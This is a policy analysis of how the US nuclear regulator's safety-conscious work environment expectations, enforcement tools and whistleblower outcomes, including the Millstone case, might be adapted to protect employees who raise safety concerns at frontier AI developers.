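# Adapting nuclear safety-conscious work environment requirements to frontier AI developers

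## What a safety-conscious work environment is, and who wants one at AI companies

A safety-conscious work environment (SCWE) is a workplace where managers encourage employees to raise safety concerns, review and answer those concerns, and do not punish anyone for raising them. The term comes from the US nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, expects every license holder to maintain such a workplace and to ensure that its contractors do too.

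No US regulator polices workplaces in this way at the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2024, several groups of current and former employees of these companies have asked for something similar. The NRC expects more than the absence of retaliation, and whether the nuclear arrangement could work in the AI industry depends a good deal on those expectations.

### What the NRC expects

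The NRC set out its expectation in a 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*. The agency had appointed a review team in 1993 because of questions about how it handled retaliation, and the team recommended such a statement.

The obvious part of the definition is that employees can take a concern to the company's managers or to the NRC without suffering for it at work. The NRC prefers that the company hear first, because the company runs the plant, knows its equipment and has the people to fix it. The agency describes itself as a "safety valve", and its brochure for workers repeats the advice to try management first (NRC, 2017), but it does not require them to do so. When some commenters objected that a 1995 draft would scare workers away from the NRC, the agency cut a sentence saying that nearly everyone who came to it would still have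 a duty to inform their employer. It also warned companies that it would closely examine any case where they punished a worker for bypassing management.

In the rest of the definition, the NRC expects the company to review each concern promptly, prioritize it according to its potential safety significance, resolve it, and report back. The agency's current summary, *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, specifies that the feedback should go to the person who raised the concern and, where appropriate, to other employees.

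A company could neglect these duties without punishing anyone. If it let every report sit in a queue, its workers would soon stop writing them. Reports need to be prioritized because there are so many. In 1996 the NRC put the number at hundreds of concerns a day across the industry, and acknowledged that some are minor or wrong. Workers need feedback even when their concerns are wrong. Suppose a worker reports a crack in a pipe support that engineers have already analyzed and found harmless. Unless someone tells the worker about the analysis, the worker will know only that nothing happened after the report.

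Retaliation matters to an SCWE mainly because of its effect on other workers. If they believe a colleague lost a job for raising a concern, they may keep their own concerns to themselves. The NRC calls this reluctance a chilling effect and treats it as a danger to the plant. This focus on other workers distinguishes an SCWE from ordinary whistleblower protection. The NRC concentrates on what the company did and doesn't obtain personal remedies, so a nuclear worker who wants to recover lost pay files a complaint with the Department of Labor.

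The agency also recognizes that some people will never feel comfortable going to their supervisor, even at a well-run plant. It suggests other routes, such as an open-door policy, an ombudsman, or an employee concerns program, a company office outside the normal chain of command that receives and follows up on concerns. The 1996 statement did not require any of these or create any other new legal requirements, although binding rules prohibit retaliation. The policy is still in use. The NRC (2026) sent the nuclear company Holtec a public letter after an inspection found a chilled work environment there.

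### Licensed reactors, unlicensed models

A company needs a license before it may run a nuclear reactor, and it can lose that license. The NRC issues one for every commercially owned nuclear power plant in the country, according to its *Operating Reactor Licensing*. An operating license lets the owner run the reactor at a stated power level and keep nuclear fuel on the site. It remains valid only while the company meets the restrictions and commitments in its application, according to *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, a guide from GAIN, a federal program for reactor developers. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC may revoke a license over a material false statement in the application, or because it discovers conditions that would have justified refusing the license at the start. So when the NRC says it "expects" something of a licensee, meaning a company that holds a license, it does so as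 the agency that controls that company's permission to operate.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. US laws and bills usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties, such as publishing a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Companies that cross the compute threshold acquire obligations, but they don't need a license or other approval that officials could later revoke.

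### Why employees often see a hazard first

Workers' reports matter at a nuclear plant partly because inspectors see only a fraction of the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that reviewed the NRC's record for 2010, estimated that the agency audits about 5 percent of plant activities a year. That figure is old and comes from a critic, but the NRC also stresses the importance of workers. Its fact sheet *Allegations* calls their knowledge and insight "the first line of defense against accidents".

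Employees of an AI developer probably learn of risks even further ahead of regulators than nuclear workers do. A nuclear inspector at least knows what a reactor should do, but nobody knows quite what a new AI model can do until someone tests it, and the tester usually works for the developer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes bringing risk management from older industries into AI, recommends a "speak-up culture" for roughly this reason, since people at AI developers may discover new risks by chance. An employee who discovers one while running an experiment knows about it before the chief executive does and well before any government.

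Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, make a related point about regulators: outsiders rarely understand either the technology or the culture of the companies that build it. They add that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Those figures should carry less weight here because fraud is illegal and hidden, whereas a safety researcher may be alarmed by a test result that the whole team can see and that breaks no rule.

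The head start is longest for models that the public has not seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report such fears inside two of the leading developers. People outside those companies have few ways to judge whether the fears are sound.

In one case at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, employees had warning signs of an attack long before the police did. In June 2025 the company's automated systems flagged a user's account for conversations about gun violence. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Fortune (2026), about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it; the company banned the account. Eight months later, the authorities say, the same user killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge,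 British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI calls the claims about its decision-making false. In either version, an employee who disagreed with the decision had no counterpart of the NRC to take it to.

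### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known request for protection dates from June 4, 2024, when thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Neel Nanda, who was still at DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is a small piece of evidence for the fear of retaliation that the letter describes. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It followed the news that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign away their right to criticize it or lose vested equity.

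The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies, they said, have weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with anyone else, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account until effective government oversight exists. The signatories added that confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and that whistleblower law gives little help because it concentrates on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry the signatories are not yet regulated.

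*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example of a gap in whistleblower protection. Tests show that a model, after a little coaxing, gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester reports this to the government. If the release broke no law or regulation, California's main whistleblower statute does not protect the tester from being fired.

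Stephen Kohn, an attorney who represents whistleblowers, disputed the premise in a reply carried by Whistleblower Network News in *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). He said that about 45 states, including California, recognize "public policy" exceptions that could cover an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even where no one has broken the law. LawAI points out that such doctrines vary from state to state, and that even with a lawyer's help an employee often cannot predict how a court will apply them. The letter's signatories probably overstated the gap in the law, but they described fairly well what an employee could count on before deciding to speak. California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic risk where no one has broken a law.

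The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
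3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, the signatories accepted, employees should try it before going public.

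OpenAI replied the same day. It told Android Authority (2024) that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous "integrity hotline". Axios, in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), reported that OpenAI also cited a safety committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, two months before the letter, which supports the claim that it already existed. The hotline only partly answers the second principle. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations, and some matters may reach the board's audit committee. The signatories wanted a process that also led outside the company, with anonymity that an employee could verify.

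### How far the nuclear model goes beyond the letter

Each principle has a rough nuclear counterpart, though the fit gets worse toward the bottom of the table.

| "Right to Warn" principle | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism, no financial retaliation | NRC rules against punishing workers who raise safety concerns |
| Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and outside experts | An optional employee concerns program, plus reports to the NRC, which tries to protect the worker's identity |
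| Culture of open criticism | The SCWE itself, for concerns that go to managers or the NRC |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Nothing close; a worker may go to the NRC at any time |

The signatories asked for more on public disclosure than the NRC's statement offers. The statement covers concerns that workers take to their employer or to the agency, and makes no provision for the press. The signatories wanted more because in 2024 they thought they could turn only to the public if their managers would not listen, whereas a nuclear worker can go to a regulator.

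In most other respects the nuclear model goes further. The signatories asked companies for voluntary commitments. They did not ask for a regulator that sets a workplace standard, inspects for compliance and penalizes companies that fall short. The four principles also don't require a company to review a concern promptly, rank it or answer it.

Later requests go only part of the way toward the nuclear model. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is very close to the NRC's description of a chilling effect, though their account is contested. They asked OpenAI's own oversight bodies for freedom to raise concerns without fear and for well-defined internal procedures. Ganz and Koch come closer to the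 nuclear model. They want legislation, regular updates to the person who reported, and an agency with the power to act on reports, but their guide has no provision for inspecting a workplace where nobody has yet complained.

There are three objections to adopting the full nuclear requirements for AI developers. An AI developer holds no license that a regulator could restrict or withdraw if the company's workplace became hostile to people who raise concerns. Its most valuable property is secret, and an employee may have to disclose some of it to explain a safety problem to an outsider. The hazards are also vaguer, because a nuclear worker can often point to a requirement that the plant has broken, while an AI researcher may have a worrying test result but no agreed standard to judge it by.

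## How the NRC makes licensees take its expectation seriously

The NRC said in its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) that it expected all licensees to have a safety-conscious work environment, although no regulation requires one. It added that its inspectors would not use the document as a new standard for judging licensees.

Yet nuclear companies train supervisors, run employee concerns programs and set up boards of executives to review dismissals. They have good reason to, because the ban on retaliation does bind them and the NRC controls their licenses.

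### The rule underneath the expectation

The binding rule for reactors is 10 CFR 50.7 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.7). It forbids licensees, license applicants, and their contractors from discriminating against employees for "protected activity". The NRC usually refers to retaliation as "discrimination".

Protected activity includes telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation of nuclear law, refusing to take part in something unlawful after pointing out that it is unlawful, asking the NRC to act against the employer, and testifying. The employer breaks the rule if it worsens the person's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment at least in part because of that activity. It may still discipline the person for other reasons.

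Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the NRC can deny, suspend or revoke a company's license, fine it, or take other enforcement action if the company breaks the rule. The same section restricts agreements that would silence employees.

10 CFR 50.7 prohibits retaliation, but the NRC expects much more than that. Suppose an engineer reports a worn valve, and the manager says thank you and does nothing for a year. Nobody has retaliated, so the company has not violated 10 CFR 50.7, even though it has failed to do what the NRC expects. The NRC may be able to act under a separate quality rule that requires reactor owners to correct defects, and it has pointed out that a company with a poor work environment may be violating that rule too. But this only works if there is a real defect. If the engineer was wrong about the valve and nobody explained why, the company has probably broken no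 rule.

In its 1996 policy statement, the NRC added no requirements but warned that it could take action against a company, its contractor and the supervisor involved if the company had failed to establish a safety-conscious environment, "as evidenced by retaliation". The legal violation is the retaliation, which the NRC explains as a result of the poor work environment.

The expectation also affects how the agency enforces the ban. When the NRC decides on a sanction for retaliation, it considers what the company did to address the case. If a contractor retaliated, the NRC looks at whether the licensee had reviewed the contractor's policies and audited how well they worked. Since 2003, the commissioners who head the agency have allowed staff to send less serious retaliation complaints back to the company instead of investigating them, provided the whistleblower consents and the company has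 a suitable employee concerns program. Such programs are optional, and the commissioners said they meant this policy as an incentive to have one.

### Why there is no rule on the workplace itself

The NRC considered something firmer several times and backed away each time.

In its draft policy statement, the NRC (1995) said senior managers should become personally involved in retaliation cases and called feedback to employees "a necessary element" of any alternative channel for concerns. Commenters complained that parts of the draft were too prescriptive. Some thought the agency was imposing new duties without following rulemaking procedure or its own Backfit Rule, which generally requires it to show that a new demand on existing plants will improve safety enough to justify the cost. In the final version, senior managers only had to make sure that someone at the right level dealt with the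 case. That version said feedback "may be" a necessary element and made the alternative channels expressly optional.

Less than a year later the agency was thinking of going much further. A review group had reported on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where employees had long complained of retaliation, and the NRC took the findings as a sign that not every company was living up to the policy. In February 1997 it asked for comments on a regulation that would make a safety-conscious work environment compulsory. It saw three advantages:

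- A regulation would tie the workplace to the company's fitness to operate a reactor.
- The detailed obligations would fall only on companies that had failed, so good performers would notice little change.
- Companies would be less likely to fight an order in court if the NRC had published in advance what it would do and when.

The possible remedies included a compulsory employee concerns program, an independent survey of the workforce, and an outside group to oversee the workplace. The most contentious was a "holding period", during which an employee who alleged retaliation would keep pay and benefits while the company investigated the complaint. If the employee promptly took the complaint to the Department of Labor, the pay would continue until the department's first finding.

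The proposal drew 31 comments, and both the industry and one of its best-known critics opposed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that inspectors would be making subjective judgments and that a compulsory holding period would intrude on management. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the 1996 statement was enough if the NRC would enforce its existing rules rigorously. A local of the electrical workers' union was one of the few supporters. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 1998, explaining in *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* that it needed the flexibility to treat each case separately and already had sufficient powers. According to the NRC's record of the vote, every commissioner favored withdrawal.

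In 2002 the NRC again considered whether to adopt a rule. An internal task group had spent two years studying how the agency handled retaliation and recommended keeping the existing approach, with improvements. A team of senior managers reviewed the group's work and recommended a rule instead. The transcript of a briefing that December (NRC, 2002) contains most of the arguments that anyone designing a similar regime for another industry would have to address.

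William Kane, who led the senior managers' team, argued that the NRC was wrong to focus on investigating complaints after the damage was done. Under a rule, companies would have to run a concerns program, train supervisors and employees, and track indicators of the work environment, and inspectors would check these measures before anyone complained. Billie Garde, a lawyer who had served on the independent oversight team at Millstone, agreed that the agency could in principle get the same results without a rule, but she wanted one because "nothing else has worked".

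Commissioner Edward McGaffigan asked what the text of the rule would be. Kane's list struck him as "all process", and he could not see how it would have prevented the recent trouble at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Commissioner Nils Diaz said he believed the agency could regulate safety, but he could not see how it would regulate something so amorphous. Chairman Richard Meserve recalled that in 1997 the NRC had doubted its ability to judge workplaces objectively, and he asked what had changed. Kane pointed to the performance indicators the agency now used to oversee reactors. Meserve asked whether the staff could, that day, write down similar indicators for the workplace. Kane replied that some existed but that the NRC would have to develop them by consensus.

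David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had the best evidence on this point. He said a typical plant writes about 2,000 reports a year on problems it needs to correct. NRC inspectors could read all of them, yet still did not notice until too late that the systems for correcting problems at Davis-Besse and another plant were badly deficient. There is little reason to expect inspectors to do better with less data and a vaguer subject. Lochbaum also worried that a bad manager could adopt Millstone's procedures, change nothing, and dare the NRC to prove that the plant was any different from Millstone. In his slides (Lochbaum 2002, in *SECY-02-0166*), he predicted that his organization would probably still oppose a rule in 2007.

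The industry's representative, Ralph Beedle, added that a rule might itself have a chilling effect on managers' commitment to safety. This seems the weakest objection, since it could be made against almost any safety regulation.

Together, the objections make it hard to write a good rule. If the rule demands a result, such as a workforce that feels free to speak, inspectors have to measure how people feel. Procedures are easier to check, but a company can have all the required ones and still frighten its staff. This second problem seems less serious, since a duty to answer each concern within a fixed time, for instance, would at least address the case of the engineer and the worn valve. Lochbaum himself had petitioned the NRC in 1999 over training for managers, which would be very easy to check, but the agency rejected that too in 2004.

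On March 26, 2003, the commissioners disapproved the rule and said they wanted guidance on best practices instead (Vietti-Cook, 2003, *Staff Requirements*). According to the memorandum, subjectivity was "a principal objection" to regulating safety culture directly. The staff were to watch for objective measures and monitor what foreign regulators were doing.

The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004) reports that companies told the agency its guidance would become "de facto" requirements. The staff replied that the document was not a requirement, conceded that some might see it as one, and removed "best practices" from the title. The final version required no action, so the NRC didn't have to justify it under the Backfit Rule. The Department of Energy (2010), which runs its own nuclear sites, also chose not to impose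 a requirement when it refused a petition to write a regulation modeled on the NRC's guidelines.

The NRC still judged workplaces. Its staff kept looking for signs of fear in inspection findings and in the complaints the agency received, but the commissioners declined to treat an unfavorable judgment as a violation.

### From a letter to a shutdown

When the NRC withdrew the 1997 proposal, it listed the tools it already had, from meeting with managers to issuing orders. The agency doesn't have to use these tools in a fixed sequence and can skip steps, but what it must establish before using them varies widely.

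The mildest measure is a request for information, for which the NRC needs only a reason to want to know more. The warning signs it listed in 1997 included a jump in complaints of harassment, and a large number of technical complaints coming to the agency while few workers used the company's own channels. At the 2002 briefing, a senior official said that the staff took a closer look at plants with far more complaints than the norm. The Cooper plant in Nebraska crossed that threshold in 2001, and the staff decided that nothing further was necessary. The NRC makes ordinary requests under its general power to oversee licensees. It can also issue a formal demand for information, which the company must answer under oath, to help it decide whether to issue an order.

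The NRC can also send a chilling effect letter, a public letter in which it tells a licensee that its workplace appears chilled and asks what it will do about it. A finding of retaliation can prompt one. Utility Dive reported on a letter to the New Jersey utility PSEG, whose contractor had fired a security manager for raising concerns about staffing. A jury awarded the manager $400,000, and the NRC gave PSEG 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from discouraging others. An inspection can also prompt a letter, as one did for Holtec in 2026. The letter carries no penalty, and the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The NRC's instructions for these letters are in a staff manual, not a regulation. The agency is acting on the expectation alone, and its only means of pressure are publicity and the prospect of harsher action later.

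The NRC can issue a notice of violation, which is a formal citation, only if a company has broken a rule. That normally requires a finding that the company retaliated, although a failure to correct defects also counts. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the NRC assigns most violations a severity level, from IV for minor violations to I for the most significant. In retaliation cases, the level used to depend almost entirely on the rank of the manager responsible. The 2002 task group wanted to consider other factors that affect how widely news of the retaliation spreads and how much it frightens people, such as whether the company fired the employee in public view and whether the employee had gone to the NRC. The commissioners approved the task group's recommendations, with changes, the following year.

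The NRC can impose civil penalties for the more serious violations, relying on the Atomic Energy Act as well as 10 CFR 50.7. The maximum in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the largest possible fine for a one-day violation equals about nine hours of its revenue. The agency can fine a company for each day a violation continues, but it would take quite a few of these fines to approach the cost of a long shutdown. The NRC once held only plant owners responsible, so a contractor that repeatedly broke the rule could move from plant to plant without being fined. The rule now allows fines against contractors as well.

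The NRC can also act against individual managers, by sending them a notice of violation or barring them from the industry for a fixed period or permanently. A separate rule against deliberate misconduct applies to individuals directly, and the worst cases can lead to criminal prosecution. In every case the agency has to show what a particular person did and, for the heavier sanctions, that the person did it knowingly. Lochbaum complained in 2002 that the agency rarely punished people who retaliated, even when its own investigators had established who retaliated against whom. In response, the commissioners asked the staff to look into giving accused managers a right to a hearing, but said they did not mean to discourage notices against individuals.

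A confirmatory order makes a company's promises to the NRC legally binding. It usually follows a settlement that the two sides negotiated, often with a mediator, after a finding or strong suspicion of retaliation. The company agrees to measures such as training, workforce surveys or outside review of dismissals, and gives up its right to contest the order. The order can therefore make measures that are optional in the 2005 guidance compulsory for that company. Because the company consents, the NRC doesn't have to prove that its culture is bad.

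The NRC's strongest measures are orders that the company has not agreed to, which can modify or suspend its license or keep a reactor from restarting. Retaliation can be grounds for such an order, since 10 CFR 50.7 lists suspension and revocation as possible consequences. The NRC can also issue an order because of a hazardous condition or other facts that it considers sufficient, and it stated in 1998 that this authority extends to problems with the work environment. The company can ask for a hearing.

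The NRC must find that a licensee broke a rule before it can use the sanctions in the middle of this range, such as fines. Without a violation, it can still send a letter of concern based on an inspector's impressions or, in serious enough cases, impose conditions on the license because it is no longer confident that the company can run the plant safely. A legislature that copied only the ban on retaliation and the fines would copy the part of the system that depends most on proving individual cases. It would leave out the regulator's power over the license, which makes executives take the letters seriously.

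The NRC imposes serious sanctions infrequently. Morgan Lewis counts 71 escalated enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, on all subjects and not just retaliation. The rules are also still changing. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), dated July 27, clarifies when the agency will consider a fine for retaliation.

### Millstone

The NRC used its strongest measures at Millstone, a plant with three reactors on the Connecticut coast. George Galatis, an engineer with the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, had objected that during refueling the company was moving one reactor's whole core into the spent fuel pool in a way its license did not allow. He said that managers first ignored him and then made his life difficult. He took the matter to the NRC in 1995, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put his story on its cover. Other employees made similar complaints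 about how people who spoke up were treated. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut down, for a mix of routine and safety reasons, and the NRC soon decided that none could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

Most of what the company had to fix was equipment, documents and procedures that no longer matched the license. On October 24, 1996, the NRC also ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent organization, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. The oversight would continue until the company had shown by its performance that oversight was no longer needed. No regulation required any other plant to do this, and none does today.

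The overseer, a consulting firm called Little Harbor, developed a set of indicators for Millstone's workplace. The licensee had to satisfy both the consultants and the NRC that employees would raise concerns and that managers would handle them properly. McGaffigan recalled in 2002 that the agency had been very unsure how to inspect a workplace's culture, and that it let Little Harbor go first and then agreed with it. His account can support either side of the argument about rules, because the regulator lacked the expertise to judge a culture, but Little Harbor judged it well enough for the commissioners to make a decision.

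Garde thought the most important measure was a board of senior executives that reviewed every proposed dismissal, transfer or other action that might lead to a retaliation complaint. The board would ask, for example, why a supervisor wanted to fire one person for something that several others had done without consequence, and whether that person had spoken to an NRC inspector the day before. At first the board rejected 80 to 90 percent of the proposals, but within a few months it was rejecting about 10 percent. According to Garde, supervisors were still disciplining people but had learned what the executives would accept.

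These figures come from someone who helped oversee the program and was recommending it to others, and a falling rejection rate could also mean that the board had grown more lenient. But neither point easily explains the initial rate. Before the board existed, most of those actions would presumably have gone ahead. Garde attributed much of this to managers' ignorance of the nuclear rules. The rules are counterintuitive to managers from the military or other industries, because they may not insist that an employee go up the chain of command before talking to the government.

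One of the reactors restarted in the summer of 1998, after more than two years shut down, and another in the spring of 1999, after more than three. The third never restarted. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest up to then, mostly for violations in how the company had run and documented the plant. Estimates put the company's shutdown costs for repairs and replacement electricity above $1 billion, hundreds of times the fine.

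The Millstone reactors had serious technical problems that would have kept them shut for a long time even if employees had felt free to speak, and the NRC added the workplace to the list of problems to be fixed. We therefore can't tell from Millstone whether the NRC would shut down a plant that was running smoothly but had a frightened workforce. The agency's own caution about subjectivity suggests that it would be reluctant to.

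The order also came late. William Travers, the agency's top staff official, said at the 2002 briefing that a program like the one Millstone eventually adopted might have prevented the trouble if it had existed from the start. He counted this in favor of a rule, though he called the question close. Davis-Besse is a harder case for the NRC's approach because the agency had little warning there. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) names it with Millstone as a plant where severe safety problems arose because the company ignored workers or retaliated against them. According to Garde, nobody at Davis-Besse brought a single concern to the NRC in 2000. She suspected that employees had seen that nothing happened when they raised an issue. With no complaints of retaliation, the NRC had nothing to investigate under 10 CFR 50.7, and no rule backed its expectation that companies answer their employees'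 concerns. As late as 2005, the agency was still finding weak safety-conscious work environments at every type of facility it regulated.

The NRC's expectation is much stronger than ordinary government advice, but weaker than the duty to run a reactor within its technical limits. Companies worry that guidance will turn into a requirement because the agency that writes it can keep a reactor idle, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars a day, and at Millstone it made a safety-conscious work environment one of the conditions for restarting. A regulator of AI developers could copy the 2005 guidance almost word for word, but to have a similar effect it would also need the power to delay something a developer badly wants to do.

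## How well the nuclear rules have protected people who speak up

The NRC's policy could succeed in three ways. Workers might report the problems they see, those who report might keep their jobs, and reactors might have fewer dangerous failures as a result. Any one of these can happen without the others. Workers at a plant may file many reports with the government because they distrust their managers, and a worker who reports a cracked pipe may keep their job while the company ignores the crack. Most of the available figures cover complaints to the NRC, which are a small and unusual part of what nuclear workers report.

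### Do workers report?

In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations, its word for unverified reports that something is wrong in an activity it regulates. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* gives a median of three per operating reactor site. Lochbaum's figure for internal problem reports is about 2,000 a year, so nearly all reports go to the company. This is some evidence that nuclear workers write down routine defects, but weaker evidence that they would report something that embarrasses their boss.

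The NRC looks more closely at any plant with an unusual number of allegations from people on site, and two plants crossed its threshold in 2024. At St. Lucie in Florida, these allegations rose from 4 to 20. After interviewing about 75 people in the operations department, inspectors concluded that senior managers had created a chilled work environment and that most operators would not use their chain of command to raise nuclear safety concerns. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11, but inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the environment adequate.

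A low count is just as hard to interpret, as the lack of complaints from Davis-Besse in 2000 suggests. In a paper from the year after the policy statement, NRC staff (1997) had already noted that the number of allegations depends on how free workers feel to speak, but also on how well they know the NRC's process, how worried they are about their jobs, and how many problems they know of. The staff had no matching figures on the concerns that companies received and resolved themselves.

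Nobody can say what share of nuclear workers were holding back concerns when the NRC issued its policy statement, or whether the policy reduced that share, because the agency did not carry out a proposed survey. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, an NRC review team had concluded that the agency did not know how many workers were hesitant to raise concerns. Researchers at Battelle, commissioned by the team, recommended mailing a survey to workers at a sample of plants. The NRC decided against it because of the cost and because it expected other reforms to supply the information. Interviews by inspectors were a poor substitute. A 1996 study of Millstone found that inspectors generally understated the chilling effect.

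### What happens to people who report retaliation

Few people who speak up win their cases at the NRC. *'Nobody Really Cares'*, an investigation by the Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group, gives figures for two periods, including those from a 1993 study by the NRC's Inspector General. The 2024 figures come from the NRC.

| Period | Retaliation complaints to the NRC | Outcome |
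|---|---|---|
| About five years, in the 1993 study | 609 | 44 investigated, 7 enforcement actions |
| 2010 to 2016 | 687, from nuclear plant workers | About a third investigated, none upheld |
| 2024 | Complaints about reactors | 41 percent passed a preliminary test; none substantiated by April 2025, with most of those that merited investigation still open |

The NRC has investigated more retaliation complaints lately. Its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 23 new retaliation investigations, up from 11 in 2021, though Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) notes that the annual average was 40 in the four years before the pandemic. Morgan Lewis also notes that the annual report, unlike earlier ones, left out how many investigations had substantiated wrongdoing. The NRC instead reported how quickly it finished, stating that all 62 investigations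 it closed that year, on every subject, had gathered enough information within 12 months to decide the matter either way. None of the five significant investigations the agency described concerned retaliation.

One possible explanation for such a low success rate is that most of the claims are weak. An NRC spokeswoman told the Better Government Association that the agency's threshold for accepting an allegation is "very low", while the burden of proof for finding wrongdoing is far higher. Some industry officials complained, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, that workers often use the system for issues only marginally related to nuclear safety. Results from the preliminary test give this explanation some support. To pass, a worker only has to provide facts that reasonably suggest retaliation, and about 59 percent of the reactor complaints in 2024 did not pass. But some of those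 workers may not have known which managers had heard about their reports.

Another explanation may be that the retaliation is real but hard to prove. The employer writes the performance reviews, keeps the records and can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. Marilyn Lingle, who measured radiation on scrap metal at the closed Zion plant in Illinois, complained that a contractor had punished her for raising safety concerns. The NRC's investigators concluded that managers had "greatly exaggerated" their accusations against her and that her complaint was valid. After a final review with its lawyers, the agency rejected those findings. The count of zero for 2010 to 2016 therefore leaves out at least one worker whom the NRC's own investigators believed. In another case from those years, the Labor Department ordered the owner of the Palisades plant to give a security guard his job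 back, while the NRC found his claim unsubstantiated.

The success rate doesn't show which of these readings is correct. If 100 workers complain, only two of them suffered retaliation, and the NRC upholds both complaints, the system has worked perfectly and the rate is 2 percent. The rate is also 2 percent if 30 of the 100 suffered retaliation, 20 of them settle with their employers, and only two of the other ten can prove their case.

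Settlements make it hard to judge the rules by the outcomes of NRC investigations, because a company with good lawyers will tend to settle the claims it expects to lose and leave the weaker ones to the agency. According to the NRC, more than a quarter of the complaints from 2010 to 2016 were settled before any investigation. Withdrawals add to the difficulty. By April 2025 the NRC had closed about a quarter of the 2024 complaints that passed its preliminary test, and in 83 percent of those closed cases the worker had withdrawn after the agency offered mediation or an investigation. Those workers may have withdrawn because their cases were weak or because they were worn out.

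Weak claims probably explain much of the low rate, but they explain less convincingly why the NRC upheld none of its 687 complaints. Over roughly the same years, the Labor Department, which hears whistleblower complaints from many industries, found merit in 388 of more than 20,000, or about 2 percent. At that rate, the NRC would have upheld about 13. The comparison is rough because the two agencies apply different tests to different mixes of cases.

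Figures on proven retaliation can miss workers' reluctance to raise safety concerns, as they did at St. Lucie. The NRC closed all six of the plant's 2024 retaliation complaints without substantiating any. But half of them involved the operations department, where the agency had confirmed that most operators were unwilling to take safety concerns up the chain of command. It issued no chilling effect letters that year, to St. Lucie or anyone else.

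### Slow cases and private settlements

The best figures on nuclear cases at the Labor Department, which can order back pay or reinstatement, are old and come from a GAO review of decisions from fiscal year 1994 through the first nine months of fiscal year 1996. At that time, a case could go through an investigation, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a final decision by the Secretary of Labor.

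By law, the Labor Department was supposed to resolve a retaliation complaint within 90 days. The investigation alone took an average of 128 days, and the judge's recommended decision took another 271. The Secretary of Labor's office then took an average of 3.3 years on the decisions it issued in 1994, though it had cut this to 1.3 years by 1996. Some cases lasted more than five years, during which the worker might be unemployed and paying a lawyer. The delays also helped some employers avoid NRC fines, because the NRC often waited for the Labor Department's decision and the five-year limit for imposing a fine sometimes passed first.

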